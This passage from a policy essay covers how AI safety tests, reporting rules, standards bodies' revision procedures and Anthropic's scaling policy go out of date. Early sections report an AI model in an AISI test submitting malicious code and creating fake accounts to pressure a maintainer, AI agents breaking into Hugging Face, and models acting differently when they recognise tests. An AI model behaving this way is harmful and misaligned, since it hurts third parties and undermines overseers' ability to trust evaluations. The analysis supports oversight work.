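The effect of saturation on a rule depends on how the rule uses the score. If developers must add safeguards above 60 percent, they will have to add them to every new model, which is cautious but doesn't show which models need stronger protection. If developers use low scores to argue that a model is safe, they lose that argument and need other evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the safety level that Anthropic had assigned to that model but thought the company's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for later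 ones. The measurement problem remained in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also become obsolete because models recognise it and behave differently. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When AISI later repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

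The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model attacks in 40 percent of cases when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises three-quarters of tests, evaluators will record an attack rate of 10 percent. A safer model that attacks in 10 percent of all cases would get the same result, although it would attack only a quarter as often in real use.

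AISI's other findings complicate this explanation. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, so its attacks don't seem to have depended on a belief that nobody would be hurt. A model that recognizes a test could also look worse than it is, if it treats a hacking scenario as an exercise and attacks more freely. And even when a model says it is being tested, that belief may not have changed what it did. The 2026 evidence gives good reason to distrust a falling attack rate on a familiar test, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is real.

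Models are probably more likely to recognize a test once it is written into a standard. Standards have to be available to the people who follow them, and a published scenario can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. Evaluators can keep a scenario secret, but then outsiders can't check that it is fair or still difficult. A standard can avoid some of this problem by requiring realistic tests without printing them, but it then relies on whoever designs the tests.

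### Reporting, staff channels and outside review

METR's survey of safety frameworks provides a rough way to compare procedures with thresholds and tests. Its first edition, in August 2024, covered three companies. The December 2025 edition covered twelve:

| Element of the framework | August 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 3 of 3 | 9 of 12 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 3 of 3 | 7 of 12 |
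| Conditions for halting development | 3 of 3 | 8 of 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 3 of 3, as intentions | 12 of 12 |
| Provision for updating the framework | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 |

The original three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) still had every element in December 2025. The percentages fell because some of the nine newcomers never adopted the more demanding elements, not because companies kept procedures and dropped thresholds. Companies may also find it easier to promise oversight than to say when they would stop developing a model. The survey is therefore better evidence of how readily companies adopt each element than of how quickly it goes out of date.

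METR's report records whether a framework has an element, such as capability thresholds, but the details of that element can change while it remains in place. For example, OpenAI once rated its o1-preview model "medium" risk, but the OpenAI framework covered in METR's latest edition defines only "High" and "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI had capability thresholds throughout, yet a standard that copied its earlier levels would now be out of date.

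Risk management offers better evidence that procedures last. ISO 31000, a general standard from 2018, sets out a sequence of planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. Ziosi and colleagues still organised their 2026 review of open problems in frontier AI around these stages. They found conflicts with newer practices at AI companies, but more capable models had not made the sequence obsolete, as they do with tests they saturate.

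The thresholds in safety procedures can fail quickly. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year had to be reported.

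In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Companies would also have to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The bill would keep the duty to report but change what triggers it. If New York and Illinois copied a weak trigger from SB 53, each would have to amend its own law.

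Age only partly explains this failure. A trigger based on casualties would have excluded near misses on the day the law was signed, but the omission mattered less before AI agents started breaking into other companies' systems. The law's protections for staff who report dangers had a weakness from the start. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. Legislators should fix that weakness, but it isn't evidence that staff reporting channels become outdated.

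Staff reporting channels could still become outdated, because they work only if employees see what is going wrong. Anthropic says that AI systems are automating more of the work of building their successors. If agents do most of that work, fewer people will be in a position to notice problems, however well the law protects those who report them.

External review has remained useful so far, but reviewers now need more access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, describes how reviewers received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The risk report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring. By September, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company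 was planning to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A rule written in February that entitled reviewers to documents and written answers would already have guaranteed less access than Anthropic was planning to give.

Deadlines also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to mid-July. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

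### Which parts are risky to fix

A named test with a fixed pass mark is the riskiest thing to put in a standard. It may be informative for only a year or two, and publishing it can shorten that time. A compute threshold is nearly as risky when a law uses it to exempt individual models from safety duties, but less risky when it only selects which companies regulators examine. Duties to report incidents, protect staff and admit outside reviewers are the safest to lock in early, as long as their triggers, deadlines and access rights can still change.

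## How standards bodies and industry groups revise what they publish

To correct an outdated deadline or trigger, somebody has to notice it, have the right to raise it, and win enough votes to change it. Standards bodies and industry groups organise this process very differently. If nobody acts, most leave the old text in force, while a few retire it automatically.

### The route to a new ISO or IEC standard

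ISO and IEC have followed a single set of rules since 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) explained the rules to its committees in a circular in May 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) give the full procedure in the 21st edition of their directives. National standards bodies cast the votes, and some thresholds count only "participating members", the countries that have agreed to take an active part in the committee.

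| Stage | What happens | Time set by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five countries must supply experts. | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft. | None |
| Committee | Countries comment until the chair judges that they have reached consensus. The chair can skip this stage. | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
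| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and can submit technical comments. | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, which nobody can change at this point. A draft that needed no technical changes after the enquiry skips this vote. | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects small errors and publishes the standard. | 6 weeks |

Voting and consultation take 38 weeks, or about nine months, if each stage has one round and lasts the default period. An international standard usually takes three years, so most of that time goes on drafting, answering comments and administration. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. The limit excludes time that laboratories spend comparing results from a proposed test, so the deadline gives a committee no reason to skip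 that work.

Committees can also use a preliminary stage to study emerging technologies that are not mature enough to standardise. They have up to 24 months before they must propose a standard or drop the project.

At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 20 participating members vote for a draft and 10 vote against it, the draft just meets the first condition. If eight other countries also vote, all in favour, it still fails, because 10 of the 38 votes are negative, which is slightly more than a quarter. With ten other countries in favour, it would pass. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

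A flaw that somebody points out during the final vote stays in the text if the draft passes. ISO and IEC keep the comment for the next review. The committee can start work on a revision before that review, as soon as the current draft reaches the enquiry stage.

### Changing a published standard

A committee can decide to revise a standard at any time. The revision skips the proposal vote but otherwise goes through the same stages as a new standard, with the same 36-month limit. An outside researcher who finds a fault has to persuade a national body or another participant in the system to raise it.

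The quicker procedures in the rules are of little use for outdated content. ISO and IEC can issue a correction for an accidental error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, but not for information that has become outdated since publication. A testing laboratory can ask for a clarification, and the responsible group has to reply within four weeks of accepting the request, but the clarification can't change any requirement. So if a standard for AI tests gave a pass mark of 60 percent because of a typing error, the committee could fix it quickly, but if 60 percent was right in 2026 and wrong in 2027, it would need an amendment or a revision.

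An amendment reopens only part of a standard, so nobody can use it to restart old arguments about the rest, but it must still go through the drafting and voting stages. A committee can publish only two separate amendments to a standard before it must produce a new edition.

A committee that expects frequent changes can ask for a maintenance agency, a group that keeps the document up to date. The board that supervises technical work at ISO and IEC has to approve the agency's rules and any power it has to make changes on its own. A maintenance agency would suit a list of test questions or known attacks much better than ordinary revision does, provided the committee asks for one early, because ISO and IEC want to make the decision before they publish the standard.

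Committees can also publish documents that are easier to approve than a full standard:

| Document | When a committee can use it | Vote needed to publish | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The usual result of a project | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No maximum |
| Technical Specification | The subject is still under development | Two-thirds of participating members voting | No maximum |
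| Publicly Available Specification | The market needs something urgently | More than half of participating members voting | Six years, after which the committee converts it or ISO and IEC withdraw it |
| Technical Report | The document only gives information | More than half of participating members voting | No maximum |

Publicly Available Specifications come closest to what people who worry about lock-in want. They expire, and a committee can publish competing ones on the same subject, so two methods of testing AI models could both be available while researchers found out which was better. But these specifications can last six years, and many AI benchmarks stop being informative after about two. A committee can choose an earlier expiry date but doesn't have to.

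### Reviews that leave the text alone

Until May 2027, ISO is keeping its old system of reviewing every standard at least once every five years. If a committee hasn't started a review by the five-year deadline, ISO automatically sends its members a ballot. Members say whether their country uses the standard, whether its laws refer to the standard, and whether the standard is technically sound. If fewer than five countries use the standard, ISO proposes to withdraw it.

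ISO made voting on its systematic reviews compulsory for participating members in May 2016 because so few members were replying to the ballots, according to *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, an OECD questionnaire that ISO filled in about its own practice. Compulsory voting produces more replies, but they are not necessarily informed. ISO leaves each national body to decide how to consult, and acknowledges that a body that consults too few people, or the wrong ones, may give incorrect answers.

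ISO also reports that the reviews have kept its catalogue up to date, but this is its own assessment, and the catalogue still contains some standards that seem obsolete. For example, ISO lists its standard for ALGOL 60, a programming language from 1960, as confirmed. Keeping it does no harm, because hardly anyone writes programs in ALGOL 60, but a review meant to remove unused standards should probably have removed it.

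From May 2027, a "stability date" will replace the automatic ballot. This is the year until which a committee expects a document to stay unchanged. For a first edition, it can be no more than five years away. Before each date, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. If it confirms the document, it can choose a new date up to 12 years later, and it can do this any number of times.

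The new system allows both more frequent and less frequent reviews than the old one. A committee is supposed to consider how mature the subject is, so an AI committee could set a review date two years away. It could also confirm a standard in 2028 and not have to review it again until 2040. ISO used to review Technical Specifications, which exist for unsettled subjects, at least every three years, but the first review can now be five years away.

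The maintenance rules set no automatic penalty for a committee that misses the date. ISO and IEC withdraw a Publicly Available Specification when it reaches the end of its life, but an International Standard has no such default, and at ISO it usually stays in force if the committee does nothing. IEEE is stricter, because a standard there loses its active status if it isn't revised at least every ten years, though that is still slow.

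A researcher could work out how often reviews end in confirmation from ISO's *International Standards in process*, which gives monthly lists of confirmed and withdrawn standards. The rate would be hard to interpret, because committees confirm some standards after careful study and others because nobody wants to rewrite them. A better measure would be how many confirmed standards had known faults at the time of the vote.

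Confirmation is also the easiest choice for the people voting. CEN's *Review of European Standards* describes a similar five-year review in Europe and states that members who vote for a revision should commit to taking part in it. A member that votes to confirm takes on no further work. The policy is sensible, since a revision without volunteers would fail, but it probably leads busy national bodies to leave doubtful standards unchanged.

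ISO 9001, the quality management standard, shows how long a text can last under the five-year system. The current version dates from 2015. SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check* reports that ISO's committee decided after a scheduled review that it was still valuable. BSI, the British standards body, later gave September 2026 as the target for a new edition, 11 years after the last one. That may be reasonable for quality management, which changes slowly. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, an analysis of a large database, found that how long standards in those fields survive depends on how dynamically the technology develops, and also differs between countries. Standards bodies evidently replace some documents sooner when a technology moves quickly, though this doesn't show that they replace them soon enough.

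### The AI standards of 2023

ISO/IEC 42001, the main AI management standard from ISO and IEC, is still in its first edition, published on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its companion on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, also came out in 2023.

Under the five-year limit, both are due for review in 2028 at the latest. If the committee decided at the end of that year to revise ISO/IEC 42001, the revision would have until the end of 2031 to reach the approval stage, or the end of 2032 with an extension. The 2023 text could therefore remain the current edition for nine years under the rules. If the committee confirmed the standard instead, the text could stay unchanged until 2040.

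The committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 could begin a revision at any time. The standard's slow revision schedule may do little harm, because the standard sets management duties and doesn't name a test for dangerous capabilities.

National publication dates can make a standard look newer than it is. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records that the Slovenian standards body published the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026. That version has 2026 in its number, but its text is from 2023. CEN normally doesn't review the ISO standards it adopts. If ISO confirms a standard, the European version counts as confirmed too, and if ISO revises it, a matching European project begins. This avoids conflicting versions, but European users depend on ISO's committee to notice faults.

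### Europe's late standards

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission to one or more of the European standards bodies. If they accept, their technical committee writes a draft, publishes it for comment and revises it. National bodies then vote on the final text, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. The presumption of compliance applies only once the Commission has checked the standard against the request and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

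Developing standards for the AI Act has taken much longer than the EU planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

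The Commission originally gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, about a third of the six years it now estimates a European standard takes on average, to write standards on a subject with few settled methods. The quality management standard took three years and five months from the first request, which was 18 months late but apparently faster than normal. The comparison is rough, because the Commission may not count the six years from the date of a request.

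The delay changed the law itself. In 2026 the EU passed an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave the missing standards as one reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

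The EU could have kept the old dates and let companies prove compliance in other ways, but companies would not have known which evidence regulators would accept. Postponing the duties spared them that uncertainty but left the public without the protection for another 12 to 16 months. It also means a committee can delay a law by working slowly, whatever the reason.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendment as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, is a separate question, but the point about time is fair. The new dates give CEN and CENELEC longer to finish the first editions of their standards but don't help them correct those editions later.

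Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice instead, though following the code doesn't give them the same legal presumption. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took the average six years, the first standard for these models would appear in 2033.

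### The October 2026 proposal

The European Commission wants to cut the average time it takes to develop a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the proposal, published in October 2026 to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standards. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards bodies and let other organisations contribute technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could use interim documents to help show compliance while a committee finished the full standard. The Commission could also rely more on specifications from outside the official bodies, under certain conditions.

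If a standard still didn't arrive, the Commission could adopt its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", which it presents as a fallback for particular cases. This would make it harder for a slow committee to hold up a law, but it would also move the drafting from people who know the technology to officials who may know it less well.

OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, supports the proposal. The group's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the current system's problems. However, the four-year figure is the Commission's own estimate, and the European Parliament and EU member states have yet to examine the proposal.

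The EU can act against a bad harmonised standard before it is revised. Under the 2012 regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard doesn't meet the requirements of the law it supports. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Companies could still follow the standard, but the affected part would no longer give them a legal presumption of compliance. This removes the protection much sooner than a revision would, but it leaves companies without an approved method until the new edition arrives.

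CEN's policy is not to withdraw a standard without a replacement, normally, unless the technology is obsolete, and the old edition stays valid until the new one is ready. This makes sense for most products, but less for an AI test that gives false assurance.

### Fixed cycles for fire safety

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US nonprofit that publishes fire and electrical codes, puts each document on a revision cycle of three to five years, so revision doesn't depend on somebody deciding that a code needs it. The National Electrical Code, for example, comes out every three years.

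Anyone can propose a change to a National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standard at the start of a revision cycle. A technical committee responds to the proposals and publishes a first draft. After the public comments on that draft, the committee writes a second. NFPA's members can debate remaining disputes at a meeting before its Standards Council issues the new edition. The process takes roughly two years, so committees start collecting proposals for the next edition soon after finishing one, and anyone who loses an argument knows when they can raise it again.

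NFPA can also change a code between editions through a "tentative interim amendment". Three-quarters of the technical committee's voting members must agree that the change has technical merit, and three-quarters must agree that it is an emergency. The amendment lasts only until the next edition. NFPA automatically treats it as a proposal for that edition, so it becomes permanent only if it passes the full process.

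NFPA's process suits AI safety better than ISO's in at least one way, because it separates urgent fixes from lasting decisions. Suppose a common test environment has a hole that lets AI agents escape. Within weeks or months, an NFPA-style committee could require developers to close the hole, and leave the general rules on test environments to the next edition. Under ISO's rules, an amendment that changed the requirement would first have to go through the ordinary drafting and voting stages.

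Under the fixed cycle, users have to buy new editions and retrain their staff even when little has changed. The cycle also works less well once NFPA's codes become law, because many American states adopt a particular edition of the electrical code and take years to adopt the next. A builder may therefore have to follow a text that NFPA has already replaced.

### Standards without a review date

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards, used to require its leadership to review a specification every year if it hadn't reached the highest level of maturity after two years. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) abolished that requirement. The reviews hadn't been taking place, and the IETF had noticed no ill effects from their absence.

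The IETF never edits a specification after publishing it. Anybody can draft a replacement, and if it wins "rough consensus" and the leadership approves it, the IETF publishes it under a new number and marks the old one obsolete. Users can always find the exact text they relied on, but they have to check whether a newer document has replaced it.

AI safety standards need scheduled reviews even if internet standards do not. An internet standard is in effect tested whenever equipment from two companies has to communicate. If the text is ambiguous, connections fail, customers complain and engineers have a reason to fix it. A weak safety test produces no such complaints, because the model passes and its developer is satisfied. Nobody may learn that the test missed something until an accident occurs. Without that feedback, there is reason to doubt that AI committees will revise standards promptly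 unless a review is scheduled.

The IETF's experience also suggests that a duty to review every document each year can be so burdensome that people ignore it. Requiring fewer reviews, and only of the parts most likely to go out of date, may work better.

The web's HTML standard changes continuously, sometimes several times in a week. WHATWG, an organization with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla on its steering group, maintains it. Anyone can report a problem or propose new wording online. The editors normally accept a substantial change only if at least two browser makers support it, none strongly objects, and somebody has written tests that show whether a browser follows it. They do not hold a committee ballot lasting several weeks.

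WHATWG edits its standards continuously but keeps a permanent copy of every version, so an auditor can check what a standard required on a given day. Companies still have to keep up with the changes, which browser makers can do because they update their users' browsers automatically. But an AI developer can't adopt a new method every week during an eight-week safety study, and a regulator comparing two models needs to know that both developers used the same version of the standard.

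The rule requiring support from two browser makers keeps out proposals that nobody will use, but it also gives a handful of large companies control over what gets in. An AI version of the rule might require two leading laboratories to support any new test. If a small company or a university proposed a better test, the laboratories could keep it out by declining to run it.

### Industry groups and AI benchmarks

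The Frontier Model Forum can publish faster than any formal body because its members don't need to hold national ballots. It issued its early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024 and a longer report on capability assessments in April 2025. In those nine months, an ISO committee working to the default periods could have completed its votes and consultations but would have had no time left for drafting.

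The Forum appears to have no public rule requiring it to review a report by a certain date or withdraw one that its members no longer follow. It generally publishes a new report on a subject rather than a numbered second edition. This works for readers who follow the Forum closely, but a company that finds the 2024 document through a search engine can't easily tell which parts the members still recommend. Outsiders can report a mistake to the Forum, but only the Forum can decide to correct it.

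MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, revises more systematically, numbering its benchmarks like software. Version 0.5 of its AI safety benchmark, released in April 2024, tested for seven kinds of hazard. Version 1.0, called AILuminate, followed that December and tested for 12. Users can also tell from an early version number that they should expect changes.

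A model's results under the two versions are not comparable, because a worse result could come from the five additional hazards. Version numbers make this problem obvious but don't solve it. MLCommons could help by running a few older models on each new version, so that users could see how much of a difference in results came from changes to the test.

MLPerf, the consortium's set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, follows an even more regular schedule. MLCommons publishes results for the main benchmarks about twice a year and replaces tests that no longer reflect what customers do. In 2025, it replaced a training test based on GPT-3 with one based on a larger and newer Llama model. Chipmakers want up-to-date tests because speed on an obsolete model won't impress buyers. Safety tests lack that commercial pressure, since a developer whose model already passes has little to gain from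 a harder test. MLPerf's quick turnover is therefore only weak evidence that a consortium would keep safety tests equally up to date.

| Body | Scheduled review | Who can start a change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Within 5 years for a first edition, then up to 12 years after each confirmation | The committee | The text normally stays current |
| CEN | After 5 years | The technical committee or board; a national member or the European Commission can ask for an early review | The text stays valid |
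| NFPA | A new edition every 3 to 5 years | Anyone can submit a proposal | The next cycle begins anyway |
| IETF | None since 2011 | Anyone can write a draft | The text stays in force |
| WHATWG | None, because editing is continuous | Anyone can propose; browser makers' support is usually necessary | The text stays in force |
| Frontier Model Forum | Apparently none | Member companies | The report stays online |
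| MLCommons | Regular rounds for MLPerf; new versions of AILuminate when ready | The consortium and its working groups | The latest version stays in use |

A standards body can be both fast and open. WHATWG is the fastest of these bodies and accepts proposals from anyone, while formal committees are slow and hard for outsiders to join. Openness to proposals matters less, however, if the same few companies always decide which ones succeed. NFPA best combines openness and stability, because the public knows when it can propose changes and users know when to expect them. Its three-year cycle would still be too slow for an AI test named in a standard, unless NFPA often issued interim amendments.

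### Slow drafting and slow correction

People who complain that standards are slow usually mean the first edition takes too long. Correcting a standard adds another delay, because the committee has to decide that the text is wrong before rewriting it. The Commission's proposal mainly addresses the time spent writing.

Suppose that a European committee does nothing about a fault until the next five-year review, and that a revision takes as long as a new standard. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any time between reviews, the committee takes this long to correct it:

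| System | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 5 years, 6 years of writing | 8.5 years | 11 years |
| Review every 5 years, 4 years of writing | 6.5 years | 9 years |
| Review every year, 6 years of writing | 6.5 years | 7 years |
| Review every year, 4 years of writing | 4.5 years | 5 years |

Yearly reviews would save as much time as the Commission's whole proposal on average, and twice as much in the worst case. Even with both reforms, the average time would only just come down to four and a half years, the point at which early agreement stopped being better than waiting in the earlier example. For a confirmed ISO standard with a 12-year stability date and three years of writing, the average would be nine years and the longest 15.

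These figures tend to overstate how long writing takes, because a revision starts from an existing text and may change only a few pages. They also tend to overstate the wait before a revision begins, because committees can act before a review is due. If every committee began a revision on the day somebody found a fault, the review interval wouldn't matter and the whole improvement would come from faster writing. But ISO had to force members to vote in its ballots, which suggests that many committees need a prompt.

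A first edition also has people waiting for it. Companies needed the AI Act standards to prepare for the law, and officials, journalists and legislators noticed each missed deadline. When a second edition is late, companies keep following the first, and those that have already paid for compliance may be glad of the delay. ISO and IEC's 36-month limit can make this worse, because cancelling a late revision leaves the old edition in force, whereas a committee whose new standard is cancelled loses its project and has to explain why.

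## Whether standards that are easy to revise get weakened

Anthropic can change its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without a ballot or a public consultation. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, while ISO and IEC's AI management standard stayed in its first edition. But a company that can easily correct its own rules can also drop the ones that become burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

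### From company policy to legislation

The first version used if-then commitments and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model required the next level of safeguards before they were ready. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the risks.

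Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the policy and legislators to draw on it, and both did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. They say the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, which the code of practice spells out.

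Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising the original policy. After a year, it checked its own compliance and found four shortfalls, which it lists in a public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The policy also required tests to show that a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from danger, but in one area the tests weren't designed to show this.

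Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. Anthropic also stopped naming tests in the policy, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. That was sensible, because tests quickly become too easy. The new deadline is harder to judge, since even a better test, run every six months, can miss a model that becomes dangerous in the fourth month.

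Two changes in 2025 look more worrying. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May, it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exempt all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards the same month.

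The company argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats those safeguards) than from theft. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a requirement in the month it takes effect will struggle to persuade people that convenience played no part.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

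Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that one company can't keep the risk from AI low by itself, because if Anthropic paused and less careful developers didn't, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry.

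| | Commitment | What happened in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Pausing if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic no longer makes this a general promise |
| Dropped | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | The policy covers only the next level |
| Dropped | Security strong enough to stop state-backed theft of a model | It became a recommendation to the industry |
| Dropped | A written case that risks are under control once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic removed this threshold and kept a higher one, for a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
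| Dropped | Radiological and nuclear risks, and an assessment of cyber operations | Anthropic removed them without explanation |
| Kept | Existing level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do |
| Kept | A responsible officer, an anonymous channel for staff, and a yearly outside check on procedure | Little changed |
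| Added | Frontier Safety Roadmap | A public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments |
| Added | Risk Reports | Every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Added | Outside review of Risk Reports | Required only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |
| Added | A risk category for sabotage by AI systems | Anthropic will report on models' abilities and its monitoring of them |

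The revisions weakened only commitments about more capable models, which Anthropic had not yet built or believed it had not yet built. None of the safeguards already in place became weaker.

From the start, in 2023, Anthropic's pause promise had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 in effect made the exception the normal case. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

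Anthropic released four more versions by July, and they didn't all change the policy in the same direction. In April, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version is stricter because it covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but looser because it applies only if a model can replace a world-leading specialist.

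Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research so that it requires the overall pace of progress to double. Suppose models used to improve by 10 units a year. Other sources of progress dry up, so models would now improve by only 4 units without AI's help, but AI systems doing research bring the total back to 10. AI has multiplied the pace by two and a half, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic reasons that progress in this situation might continue at the same rate, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. The definition fits that purpose, but Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI systems for its research without reaching the threshold.

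### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had pushed for it for about a year. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and expected the company to keep improving the first version. But people inside and outside Anthropic came to treat it as a solemn promise, so any loosening looked dishonourable whatever its merits. Karnofsky says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had foreseen this.

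Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of its models. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

This pressure could have affected one decision in Anthropic's log, the removal of a threshold that was about to matter. The threshold was whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do so, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. The public probably lost little information, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of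 sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of what the threshold would have required.

Karnofsky says the old rules also distorted priorities. Security staff concentrated on stopping thieves from copying Anthropic's models, perhaps at the expense of many smaller improvements that would have protected the company more generally. The Level 4 goals were worse, because they seemed so far out of reach that they gave staff no useful direction. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". By contrast, Karnofsky credits the policy with much better defences against jailbreaks, which turned out to be difficult but achievable.

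The last part of the case is that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models come out before the studies finish.

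Anthropic gave up the pause mainly because the level 4 safeguards were too demanding, and only partly because the threshold was ambiguous. When it couldn't tell whether a model had reached the level 3 threshold, it assumed that the model had and applied the safeguards, which it had the resources to do. The same caution at level 4 would have meant halting development on uncertain evidence.

### The critics' case

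Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later. He still calls it a broken promise that people had relied on. In his view, the company now has "no commitments, only statements of intent".

Much of the evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic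 would never change them.

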